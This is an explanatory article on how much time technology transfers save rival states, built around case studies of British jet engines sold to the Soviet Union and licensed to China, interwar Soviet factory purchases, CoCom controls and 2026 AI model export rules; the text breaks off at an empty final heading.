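# Does licensing frontier technology to rival states speed up their military and industrial programmes?

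## What does a rival get when it licenses a technology?

Technology transfer to a rival is the sale, licensing or gift of products, machines, designs or training to a country that competes with the supplier's own in arms or industry. Britain sold Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union shortly after the Second World War. Western companies equipped Soviet factories during the Cold War, and today artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell access to their models across much of the world. Sellers want revenue, and their governments sometimes want influence. Critics object that the buyer reaches in a few years a capability that might otherwise have taken it a decade. To address that worry, Japan and every NATO member except Iceland coordinated their limits on exports to Communist countries from the early 1950s through a committee called CoCom.

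How much time a buyer really gains is hard to establish, partly because the word "licence" covers very different transactions.

### Two kinds of licence

A technology licence is an owner's permission to make or use a technology, and it often comes with drawings, machines and training. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product, technology or service abroad. One deal may need both, so a firm can agree a price with a foreign buyer and still have its own government refuse the export licence.

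Export licensing covers information as well as physical goods. US law defines "technology" as any information necessary to develop, produce, use, install or repair an item. According to *Technology Definitions*, a summary from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), that includes spoken remarks and whatever a visitor learns by looking. Under the regulations of BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, an engineer who explains such technology to a foreign colleague in the United States has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so officials cannot simply ban everything an army might want.

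Chinese firms must now register a deal before licensing any of 40 AI, biomedical or solar technologies for use abroad, under the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). They must name the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. Within a week, the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account with ties to state media that *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites.

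### What can pass to the buyer

In 1976 a task force advising the Pentagon ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how effectively each one passes on the skill of designing and making things. The ranking appears in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Separate subcommittees for airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors arrived at much the same order. From least to most, a buyer may get:

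| What passes | What the buyer can do afterwards | Place in the Defense Science Board ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a service | Benefit from the results for as long as the supplier keeps serving | Not on the list |
| A finished product | Use it, and take it apart | 14th, without maintenance and operating data |
| Production machines | Make parts that it could not make before, or make them faster | 11th without know-how, 6th with it |
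| Designs and technical data | Try to build the same product | 7th |
| A whole factory, ready to run ("turnkey") | Produce with the supplier's methods | 1st |
| Training by the supplier's engineers | Adapt and improve the product, and design others | 5th by itself, 2nd as part of a licence |

The task force ranked the turnkey factory first because it assumed that the supplier would actively teach the buyer. In its discussion of what matters most, however, it ranked design and manufacturing information combined with substantial teaching highest. A country that receives both can go on to design a broad range of products, while one that receives a factory without the teaching can make only one product.

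Technology licences appear at three widely separated places on the list. A licence with extensive teaching ranks second, a licence with some know-how ninth, and a licence without know-how thirteenth, just above the sale of a product. A patent by itself gives the buyer a legal right to make or sell something, but no skill. The task force noted that the buyer has often worked out the process independently, and that the patent holder asks it to take a licence only after the product has reached the market. A newspaper report that a rival has "licensed" a technology therefore reveals very little about what the rival has learned.

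The task force ranked finished products low because it believed that reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart and testing it to work out how to make it, rarely reveals current design and manufacturing methods. The Nene is the obvious case against this view, because Soviet engineers copied it from engines they had bought. The task force called its ranking arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement. Many of its members came from companies, such as Texas Instruments, General Electric and McDonnell Douglas, that stood to gain from its advice that the government stop controlling most ordinary product sales.

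### Know-how and absorptive capacity

Know-how is the practical skill of making a thing work. People learn much of it by doing and never write it down, so buyers are often disappointed with the drawings they receive.

The classic study concerns a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories he found building one, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. He met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained the failures. Anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) was too high and the laser would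 not fire. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anybody else do it. The firms that bought patent rights to the laser also got engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. They got this help with a cheap device that an experienced builder could put together in days or weeks, and a jet engine has many more details that a builder can get wrong.

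Gaps in know-how can last for decades, and they do not always favour the West. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes part of the delay to missing know-how.

What a rival gains from a licence depends on its ability to absorb the technology as well as on what the supplier offers. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, named this ability and defined it for companies as being able to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the company already knows. One of their examples is that students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than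 students for whom LISP was the first.

The same idea applies reasonably well to states. According to the Defense Science Board, active teaching works only in a country that has a clear goal with enough resources behind it, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and an industry that can supply parts, instruments and machines. Its members thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met these conditions.

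A licence should save the most time for buyers with moderate absorptive capacity. A country with very little cannot do much with the technology. A country with a great deal will learn quickly, but it might soon have developed the technology without help. Buyers in between can learn from the licence but are still some way from developing the technology themselves.

### How to measure the time saved

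The natural measure is a subtraction:

time saved = T(alone) − T(with transfer)

T(alone) is the time the rival would have needed to reach a given capability without the transfer, and T(with transfer) is the time it took with it. Both periods start on the same day and end when the rival reaches that capability. Without the transfer, the rival could still read foreign journals, hire foreign engineers, steal drawings or buy from another supplier. If another supplier is ready to sell much the same thing, the first supplier's sale saves the rival hardly any time.

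Historians can usually establish from dated records how long a rival's programme took with the licensed technology. Analysts have to infer how long it would have taken without the licence, mainly from how long the rival's engineers took to build comparable things without help and how far their own version had got when the licence arrived.

In 1976, the Defense Science Board advised officials to look at the receiving country's current manufacturing practice and how fast it had recently progressed. The Board also sketched a set of curves plotting capability against time. The "nominal gain path" shows how a country with a decent industrial base and well-funded research advances without imported technology. The steeper "teaching path" shows how a country with an adequate base advances with active instruction. The horizontal distance between the two curves at any level of capability is the time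 saved.

This works tolerably well for incremental improvement but badly for what the task force called revolutionary advances, the sudden jumps that come from a new concept, because nobody can predict when a country would have made one. The laser study includes both cases. Collins noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more complicated version of the laser, so help with that version could have saved them about six months at most. The simpler version had apparently not occurred to them, and nobody can know when it would have.

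The recipient's other projects can also mislead. States tend to buy technology where their own work is going badly, so an analyst who extrapolates from the projects that went well will set T(alone) too low and miss part of the benefit. The opposite error can arise when a government that expects a licence lets its own project idle, which makes T(alone) look longer than it needed to be. People with a stake in the sale will often choose whichever assumption suits them.

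### How a transfer speeds a rival up, and how it slows one down

A rival gains most quickly by using what it buys. An air force that buys engines can fly with them the same year, even if no one in the country understands how they work. Learning from the technology takes more time, but the benefits last longer because engineers who have mastered one process can apply it to products the supplier never sold. The task force stressed that the supplier can never take know-how back.

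A transfer also frees money and staff for other work, a gain that is easy to overlook because it appears in an unrelated programme. US Defense Department studies estimated that access to the technology held back by export controls would save the Soviet armed forces $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the resulting advantage. The figures come from a 1987 report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, which the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* summarises. They deserve some suspicion because they estimate something that had not happened and because the department had an interest in strict controls.

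But licensing also makes the buyer dependent on the supplier. A buyer that builds its plans around a supplier's parts or services is in trouble when they stop. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest AI models, which had been on sale for three days. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the order forced a shutdown of both.

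A licence does slower damage when it leads the buyer to abandon its own research. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company which fails to invest early in a field may be unable to develop the capability later, because it no longer knows enough to follow what others are doing. A state that closes its design bureau because it can now buy the product runs the same risk.

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a country needs six years to build a modern radar alone and four years with a licence. Once it has the licence, the government shelves its own radar research and moves the staff elsewhere. As a result, the country gets the next generation of radar in year 13 instead of year 12. The licence saves two years on the first radar and adds one year to the next, for a net gain of one year.

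This calculation treats a year's delay in the later radar as being as important as a year's lead in the earlier one, which a general might dispute. The country is ahead of its own schedule from year 4 to year 6 and behind it from year 12 to year 13, so the effect on its rivals depends a good deal on when a crisis comes. The answer also depends on the guess that T(alone) is six years. If it were five, there would be no net gain.

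### Weights, access and outputs

For AI, the important distinction is between having a model and using one. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as essentially the model's "knowledge". Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without asking the supplier. Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the model once they do this.

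Interface access means sending requests to a model on the supplier's computers and receiving only its outputs, often through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send the requests automatically. This is the use of a service, the lowest level in the table. But a customer who never sees the weights may still try to build a similar model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

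Chinese and American officials define "export" differently. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that the proposed controls would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not one that only lets foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website (Yicai, *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口*, 2026). The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further in the June 2026 order. His letter told Anthropic to apply for an export licence before providing either model to a foreign citizen anywhere in the world, even though Anthropic's customers use its models without holding the weights (iFeng, *美商务部长警告信曝光*, 2026, describing a copy that Bloomberg obtained).

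American rules changed again in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the export classification that a January 2025 rule had created for model weights. It also began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Renting chips is also using a service, but a company that rents enough of them can train a model and keep the weights.

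## How much time did British jet engines save the Soviet Union and China?

Between December 1946 and January 1948, Rolls-Royce delivered 55 jet engines to the Soviet Union. The sale included no manufacturing licence, yet by October 1949 Soviet factories were producing a near-exact copy of one type, the Nene, in quantity. In December 1975, Rolls-Royce sold China a full manufacturing licence for a later engine, the Spey, together with plant and training. Chinese industry took more than two decades to build it without imported parts. The Defense Science Board's ranking would suggest that China should have been faster, because it places licences with training far above finished products as a way to transfer technology.

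A jet engine squeezes air in a compressor, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The Nene and its smaller relative, the Derwent, had centrifugal compressors, in which a spinning wheel flings the air outwards. German wartime engines had axial compressors, in which successive rows of blades push the air straight back. An axial engine is slimmer for the same power and so causes less drag (Stewart, 1953, *The MIG Mystery*), but it is harder and more expensive to make.

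### A sale of engines without a licence

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. Attlee's Labour government classified the manufacturing rights as secret in July and refused to sell them. It also withheld the export licence for the engines for several months on security grounds, then granted it in the autumn under Soviet pressure. A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister, later gave this chronology to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1953).

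Clement Attlee took that decision although his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that Soviet copies might appear within three to five years. "How mad we are!" Bevin exclaimed at one meeting. Moscow had threatened that Britain could lose timber it badly needed if it refused. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes these exchanges and quotes the Air Ministry's reassurance that Rolls-Royce was confident of keeping "several steps ahead of any country" that bought an engine.

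Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, lobbied to sell the Soviets whatever they wanted, including aircraft. Attlee refused the aircraft but approved the engines on 26 September 1946, arguing that refusal would only cause worry and suspicion. *Климов* (Sukhanovsky, 2012) takes this account from the historian Jeffrey Engel. The book is an openly admiring biography of Vladimir Klimov, the designer who led the Soviet copying. Klimov's old company approved the text, but it contains designers' recollections and dated decrees that British sources lack.

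In public, ministers gave more routine reasons. John Freeman told the Commons in December 1948 that the Nene had reached the "open" list in the normal way and that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948). Low explained that a company could publish the performance of an engine on the list, but the drawings, manufacturing data and know-how normally stayed secret. The engine still needed an export licence.

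Published counts of the engines differ. On 21 February 1949 the supply minister, George Strauss, told the Commons that the Soviet Union had bought 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents (Hansard, 1949). *Flight International* gave 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents in its report of Low's June 1953 speech, but Hansard records 25 Nenes in the same speech, so the 35 is almost certainly the magazine's mistake. Strauss's figures add up to the official total of 55, and his Nene count matches the permissions he listed in Hansard (1948), for ten in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947.

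The exact number of engines Britain sold made little difference to the copying. According to Sukhanovsky, the Soviet delegation at first wanted three engines and a production licence, and the British pressed it to take many more engines. The Soviets used up six Nenes drawing the parts, analysing the materials and running endurance tests, so a British limit of ten would not have stopped the work.

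There is no good evidence that Britain granted the production licence. Sukhanovsky sometimes calls the Soviet engines "licensed", but also reports that the two sides never finalised the licence. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* states that technical documentation came with the engines. Any such documentation cannot have included full production drawings, because Soviet engineers spent two months making their own. As late as 1977, an MP asked about unpaid royalties on 100,000 "pirated" engines, and the government replied that it bore no responsibility (Hansard, 1977).

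### From the first delivery to Korea

The dates below are from Sukhanovsky, except October 1949, which is from Low's statement in Hansard. The RD-45 was the Soviet copy of the Nene, and the VK-1 was Klimov's enlarged version.

| Date | Months after first delivery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | 0 | The first engines reach Plant No. 45 in Moscow |
| Early 1947 | 1–3 | Engineers measure the Nene and draw the RD-45 |
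| 11 March 1947 | 3 | The government orders a fighter designed around the Nene |
| 30 December 1947 | 12 | The MiG-15 prototype flies with a British-built Nene |
| 15 March 1948 | 15 | Mass production of the MiG-15 begins |
| 14 May 1949 | 29 | The government orders production of the VK-1 |
| October 1949 | 34 | Fighter squadrons have the MiG-15, and factories make the Nene copy in quantity |
| November 1950 | 47 | MiG-15s shock Western air forces in Korea |

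The purchased engines let Soviet aircraft designers fly their prototype within a year, without waiting for a Soviet copy. The purchase also helped the engine factories learn to make that copy, the RD-45. Britain banned further exports in March 1948, about a year after Soviet engineers finished their drawings and in the same month the MiG-15 went into mass production.

### What the copyists had to work out

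Klimov's bureau had started on the VK-1 in mid-1946, before any British engine arrived. Its designers had several magazine articles and one photograph of a Nene cut lengthwise, which were enough to choose a layout. Sukhanovsky reports that they revised the design once they had a real Nene to study.

Soviet engineers also learned from the buying trip, when Klimov toured the Rolls-Royce works with Pavel Adamovich, a compressor specialist who studied how the company made the main parts. In a popular story, Klimov dropped handkerchiefs on the workshop floor and picked up metal shavings with them. Sukhanovsky dismisses this as factory folklore and adds that the hosts showed the visitors only what they chose to.

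The first difficulty was working out the tolerances, meaning how far a part may depart from its stated size. The engineers could easily convert inches to millimetres, but measuring a part gave them only one size, so they had to guess the range that Rolls-Royce allowed. Too loose a fit between two parts reduced the engine's performance, and too tight a fit caused defects. When designers asked to improve a few details, Klimov forbade any changes until they had more experience. Even so, the VK-1's exhaust nozzle kept burning through until the engineers shortened it slightly, and slots cut too wide in the turbine produced an unpleasant high-pitched noise.

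The turbine alloy was harder to copy. Turbine blades spin in gas at around a thousand degrees Celsius while centrifugal force pulls on them. In the German engines that Soviet engineers had copied earlier, the blades slowly lengthened until the engine had to be replaced. Measuring a blade gives its shape and chemical analysis gives its ingredients, but neither shows how the maker melted, forged and heat-treated the metal. The test pilot Stepan Mikoyan, a nephew of the MiG's designer, recalled that the alloy was the hardest part of the engine to copy. Workers at a plant building the engine told him that the British kept the workshops that made the alloy and machined the blades secret, while their own plant kept its assembly shop secret.

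Heat still limited Soviet engine designers after they had a working copy. The VK-1 gave about 20 per cent more thrust than the RD-45, and designers at Klimov's bureau remembered that Klimov let them increase its airflow but strictly forbade them to raise the temperature. Mikoyan, however, remembered the extra thrust coming from hotter gas. The first MiG-15 with a VK-1 went to state trials in September 1949. It had heavy vibration and a control system that worked badly above 6,000 metres, and it passed on the fourth attempt.

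Factory workers also needed practice. The CIA's *Aircraft Engine Plant No. 45 in Moscow* records that a team of two made five blades a day there in 1946. By 1948 the quota for such a team was up to 40 a shift. The Nene copy did not yet exist in 1946, so the workers must have started learning on an earlier engine.

Klimov's earlier work with foreign engines largely explains how quickly the Soviet Union copied the Nene. He had built French piston engines under licence before the war and mass-produced his own versions during it. In September 1945 his factory delivered its first copies of the German Jumo 004 jet engine, using many German parts. When the Nenes arrived, the Soviet Union therefore already had most of the capacity it needed to absorb the technology.

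### Were two years saved?

The best-known estimate comes from Duncan Sandys, supply minister in the Conservative government that replaced Attlee's. He told the Commons in April 1953 that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years (Hansard (1953)). Low explained the figure two months later, saying that Britain had led by about five years in 1946 and by three years or less in 1949 "in this type of engine".

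Low's figures can be used to estimate the time saved. If the Soviet Union was five years behind in the autumn of 1946, it would have matched the Nene on its own in about the autumn of 1951. It was making the copy in quantity by October 1949, so T(alone) is five years, T(with transfer) is three, and the sale saved two. The dates support the three-year figure, but Low offered no evidence for the five, and he was attacking the other party's record.

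Other politicians gave very different answers. In 1951 the Labour MP Arthur Woodburn claimed that the Ministry of Supply's experts had thought the Russians could not learn anything new from the engines. In the same exchange (Hansard, 1951), the air minister Nigel Birch reported that captured MiG-15 engine parts were copies of the Nene, some developed to give more thrust. Woodburn's claim is hard to believe, because engineers who already knew how to build such an engine would not have copied one so exactly. At the other extreme, according to Sukhanovsky, the Conservative MP Air Commodore Harvey told the Commons in July 1950 that the sale had saved the Russians ten to twelve years.

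A better test is what Soviet designers would have used instead. They already had copies of two German engines, the Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, which powered the Yak-15 and MiG-9 fighters on their first flights in April 1946. These gave about 900 and 800 kilograms of thrust, against 2,270 for the more powerful version of the Nene. They also wore out quickly, because wartime Germany had been short of nickel and chromium. German engineers at Kuybyshev finished an improved BMW 003 in August 1947, according to the CIA's *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* (1953). But improving so weak an engine would hardly have helped the MiG-15, which needed a single engine with more than twice its power.

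The second possibility was Arkhip Lyulka's own axial engine. Harrison's *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004) describes how Soviet designers had competed for state money for jet projects since the 1930s, so Lyulka had earlier work to build on. But his wartime engines were less effective than the German ones, according to History of War's *Early Soviet Jet Fighter Development*. Sukhanovsky adds that Soviet engineers worked for a very long time to get the stages of an axial compressor to run together.

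The VK-1 is the most useful comparison, because Klimov's bureau began it without a British engine. Sukhanovsky says a new type of engine usually takes five to seven years to develop. Counting from mid-1946, that would put an unaided VK-1 between mid-1951 and mid-1953. The actual engine went into production in May 1949, about two to four years earlier. A saving nearer two years seems more likely, since Klimov's team was imitating a layout that it knew to work. But most of its designers had trained on piston engines and had to take courses in jet theory.

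Without the sale, Soviet buyers or spies might also have found the engine elsewhere. Rolls-Royce licensed the Nene to the French company Hispano-Suiza, and Emanuel Shinwell, a minister in Attlee's government, argued in 1950 that the Russians would have got the information anyway. Low replied that they had got it from the engines Britain sold them. That is true, but it does not show what they would have done without those engines. A French leak in 1948, for example, would have considerably reduced the time the sale saved them.

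In May 1954, Western agents at a Moscow parade filmed new bombers whose axial engines appeared to be far more powerful than the Avon, the advanced Rolls-Royce engine of the day. Smithsonian magazine concludes that the Soviets had not needed British or American engines to produce their own. The designers of the Soviet engines may have learned something from the Nene, so the parade gives only a rough upper limit on the time saved. Still, a country that had such engines in 1954 would not have needed until the end of the decade to build something as good as the Nene, so Harvey's estimate of ten to twelve years is far too high. Two years looks about right, and three is quite possible.

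The parade also counts against the argument, made by some of the sale's defenders, that the Nene usefully diverted the Russians from axial engines. Low had found no evidence of such a diversion in 1953, and Lyulka and another designer, Alexander Mikulin, carried on with axial engines while Klimov copied the British one.

The two years saved mattered a great deal because the Korean War began during them. Without the sale, the MiG-15 would have reached squadrons in about October 1951, nearly a year after it appeared over Korea. There it was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 could match it. The Soviets might have used another engine in the meantime, but none they had in 1950 came close to the British one.

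Rolls-Royce was right that it would stay ahead in design. By 1953 British companies were already abandoning engines like the Nene for axial ones such as the Bristol Olympus, which gave twice the thrust with a smaller diameter. Soviet bombers still lacked engines of the Avon's type when the Comet airliner entered service in 1952 (Engel 2000, *We are not concerned who the buyer is*). But the Air Ministry had compared British designs with Soviet ones and overlooked how long a new design takes to reach a squadron. In 1951 the US Air Force's General Hoyt Vandenberg told a secret Senate hearing that the improved Soviet copies were "superior to any jet engine we have today".

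### The Spey licence

In December 1975, after more than three years of contacts, China bought the right to make the military Spey, the engine of Britain's Phantom fighters. Britain set no limit on military use. The Soviet government, which had gained much from the Nene, had repeatedly urged London not to sell.

In April 1982 The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (5)* described the engines China was building at Xi'an under the licence as expensive failures. The Chinese air force would not buy them, because they were too small for its bombers and too large for its fighters. China had apparently bought the engine before designing an aircraft for it. Officials were trying to persuade the navy to use it in patrol boats.

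The Spey eventually powered a Chinese aircraft, the JH-7 fighter-bomber. The first engines were British-built Speys that workers took out of storage, stripped down, fitted with new parts where necessary and retested. Ye Xinnong, the navy's chief representative for the engine, described the later steps in a military newspaper interview reposted in China Defense Blog's *JH-7A's WS-9 Qinling engine* (2010). Workers built a partly Chinese version and then a wholly Chinese one, the WS-9 or Qinling. Approval for production and a small batch followed, and then large deliveries of a new version of the JH-7.

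Ye gave no dates for any of these steps. The blog concludes that the engine became fully Chinese by the spring of 2009, but the interview mentions that spring only as the time when an engine was first repaired and tested in the field. StrategyPage (2010) dates the start of production to the late 1990s and reports problems until about 2009. Its account needs some caution because it calls the Chinese effort piracy, although China had paid for a licence. Aerospace Engines A to Z lists a revival of the engine in 1998 and its newest version in 2003.

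The safest conclusion is that China could make the whole engine by October 2009, when the new JH-7s flew over Beijing in the National Day parade, and probably some years earlier. A date around 2003 would fit the evidence. If that date is right, China took about 28 years from the licence to reach full independence. The 2009 date gives a maximum of 34 years.

### Why the licence took so much longer

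Part of the gap arises because the Soviet figure of 34 months counts the time to production in quantity, while the Chinese figure of decades counts the time until no part came from abroad. Xi'an was already building Speys with some imported parts by 1982, little more than six years after the contract. China took perhaps twice as long as the Soviet Union to reach first production, and the rest of its delay came after that.

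Xi'an's biggest problem was probably that it had no aircraft to put its engine in. The Soviet government, by contrast, ordered a fighter for the Nene three months after the first delivery, and by 1950 its factories were building more than 200 MiG-15s a month. Each needed an engine, so workers got constant practice and faults soon showed up. Xi'an had no large orders for engines, so its engineers had little reason to replace the most difficult British parts and few chances to get better at making them.

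The Spey was also much harder to build than the Nene. Rolls-Royce had given the Nene a centrifugal compressor partly because it was simple and quick to make, and the engine had one compressor wheel and one turbine stage. The Spey is a turbofan, which sends some of its air around the hot core, and its axial compressors have many stages that must work together. Soviet designers struggled for years in the 1940s to get such stages to work together, and they would surely have needed far more than 34 months to copy a Spey if Britain had sold them one.

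The two countries also differed in their supply of finished engines. After March 1948 the Soviet Union could not buy any more Nenes and had to rely on engines it built itself. China had British-built Speys in storage, and StrategyPage claims that Rolls-Royce quietly continued to export some engines and technical help after the 1989 arms embargo. If so, the JH-7 could fly without a Chinese engine, and replacing the imports was less urgent.

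The licence may have saved China time even though results came slowly. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues point out in *Powering Proliferation* that only a handful of countries can design and build military jet engines, and China has spent billions of dollars trying to join them. Aerospace Engines A to Z lists two other Chinese turbofans, the WS-6A and the WS-8, as cancelled. If those are a fair guide to what Chinese designers could do alone, T(alone) for an engine like the Spey may have been longer than 30 years. Nobody can calculate the saving, because China never finished a comparable engine of its own in that period.

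## What did Western factories and machine tools do for Soviet industry and arms?

The British jet engines came late in a long series of purchases. From 1929 the Soviet Union openly bought whole factories, aircraft engines and tanks from the West, mostly from American firms. It kept buying factories and machine tools during the Cold War, while Western governments tried to restrict such sales. The early purchases probably let the Red Army mechanise several years sooner. Politicians and officials claimed larger effects for the later purchases, on much weaker evidence.

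### Factories, engines and tanks before the war

In 1928 Soviet factories built fewer than 1,000 motor vehicles. In May 1929 the Ford Motor Company agreed to help set up a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod, later renamed Gorky, and an assembly plant in Moscow. Ford supplied detailed drawings of the buildings and equipment and sent engineers and foremen to oversee the start-up, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company's Foundry at Molotov Avtozavod, Gorky, USSR, 1935*, a museum catalogue entry. People's World reports that 200 Soviet workers went to the United States for training. In return, the Soviet government promised to buy 72,000 unassembled vehicles and spare parts for about $30 million, a figure from Automotive History's *Ford signs USSR deal*.

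Soviet versions of Ford's Model A car and AA truck came off the Gorky line in 1932, as RFE/RL's *History Of The Volga* records, less than four years after the agreement. The truck became a mainstay of Red Army transport. The plant also built light tanks and the GAZ-67, a jeep-like car that still had a Model A engine. The contract entitled Soviet engineers to whatever Ford developed over nine years. However, they turned down Ford's V-8 engine, reportedly because they doubted that they could absorb it, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The two sides ended the agreement in November 1934, and Gorky kept building trucks derived from the Model A until well after the war (Unique Cars and Parts' *The History of GAZ* gives both dates). Ford's help quickly gave the Soviet Union mass production, but of a 1920s design that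 it kept for some twenty years.

Albert Kahn, a Detroit architect who had designed plants for Ford, also designed the Soviet tractor factories. JTA's *Soviet Commissions Detroit Jewish Architect to Design $4,000,000 Tractor Factories* announced the first commission, a Stalingrad plant with a capacity of about 40,000 tractors a year. It produced its first tractor in June 1930. A second plant followed at Chelyabinsk, and from 1930 to 1932 Kahn's firm acted as consulting architects for all Soviet industrial construction, according to the University of Michigan's *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit*.

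Both plants made tanks during the war. Stalingrad built large numbers of T-34s. Chelyabinsk produced 18,000 fighting vehicles and 48,500 tank engines between 1941 and 1945, according to WW2DB's *Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant file photo*. Inventing Europe's *The largest convertibles ever* says that tank building was generally a separate industry and that the belief in quick conversion, which those numbers encouraged, is exaggerated. Key Military's *From Tractors to Tanks* describes tanks at Stalingrad as a later consideration. Much of what made Chelyabinsk a tank factory arrived by train in 1941, when the government evacuated a tank works from Leningrad and a diesel engine plant from Kharkov and housed them in Kahn's buildings. Inventing Europe adds that the legend of the converted tractor lines later helped American policymakers justify their embargoes.

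In 1933 the Soviet Union bought a licence for the Wright Cyclone, an American air-cooled aircraft engine. Workers at Perm started in 1934 by assembling American parts, and within a couple of years they were making the engine themselves as the M-25. It gave the I-16 fighter about 700 horsepower. The engine in the first version of the I-16, also a licensed foreign design, produced 480. I-16s were fighting in Spain by November 1936. Perm's chief designer, Arkady Shvetsov, built on the Cyclone for years, and his later ASh-82 powered the La-5 and La-7 fighters of the Second World War.

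The tank purchase was much smaller. In 1930 Soviet buyers bought two turretless tanks from the American inventor J. Walter Christie, along with production rights. Christie's suspension, which used large wheels on long springs, let a tank cross rough ground at high speed. The first Soviet copies appeared at a Moscow parade in November 1931, and the Kharkov factory was soon mass-producing them as the BT. The factory stopped making its own design, the T-24, after about 25 tanks. BTs fought in Spain and against Japan, and the army lost thousands of them in the summer of 1941. By then Kharkov's designers had used Christie's suspension in the T-34, which was much better armed and armoured.

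No one knows how long Soviet designers would have taken to think of such a suspension. The time saved is easier to judge for trucks, because an industry that built fewer than 1,000 vehicles in 1928 could hardly have equipped a plant like Gorky's by 1932 without help. The Soviet Union also brought in many foreign specialists. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) uses records of more than 5,000 North American specialists from a single recruitment drive for Karelia's wood-processing industry.

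### How CoCom worked

Large contracts with Western firms largely ended after the First Five-Year Plan. Apart from American wartime aid, the Soviet Union then relied mainly on copying and espionage until Stalin died in 1953, according to *Reassessing Cold War Europe*. When it returned to the market, it faced CoCom's export controls.

The committee began work in January 1950. It had no treaty, and its members may never have written their agreement down. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the OTA study, describes three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the third list, which divided goods into those they would not sell, those they would sell only in limited quantities, and those whose use they had to monitor after the sale. A firm that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to request an exception.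 Officials from the member states met every week in Paris to consider these requests and had to agree unanimously. The committee could not punish a member that ignored it.

At first the United States could use aid to put pressure on Western Europe over its trade with Eastern Europe. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while that trade came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list kept by CoCom, the Western export-control committee, shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, then grew to 149 by 1976. Exceptions to the embargo rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States asked for about half of them despite its reputation for strictness, largely because American firms led the world in computers. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom and made some of the same products. When the United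 States alone refused a sale, the Soviet Union could therefore often buy from another country.

### Trucks from the Kama River

In the late 1960s Fiat coordinated the building of a huge car plant at Togliatti, on the Volga. About 2,500 Western technicians helped install and start it, and 2,500 Soviet technicians trained in Italy. Soviet planners also wanted a Western company to lead their next project, a truck plant on the Kama River. None would take it on, and the US defense secretary opposed an American firm doing so because the army might use the trucks. The Soviet Union therefore acted as its own general contractor. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) traced the plant's later problems to poor coordination between technologies from different suppliers.

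The project alarmed American conservatives. Phyllis Schlafly's column *Exporting U.S. Technology* put the plant's eventual capacity at 150,000 to 200,000 ten-ton trucks a year and complained about its large American computer. The worry about military use was justified. OTA reported in 1979 that the Soviets had altered equipment at Kama to produce military vehicles. The safeguards were also weak. The computer's supplier sent the Commerce Department large volumes of printouts showing how the plant used its machine time, but officials at best spot-checked them.

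The Soviet army had been driving Soviet-built trucks since the 1930s, so the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) classed a truck plant as a technology that makes an existing military capability cheaper or more efficient. The plant gave the army more trucks and freed money and engineers for other work, but it did not speed up the development of any new weapon.

### Ball bearings and missile accuracy

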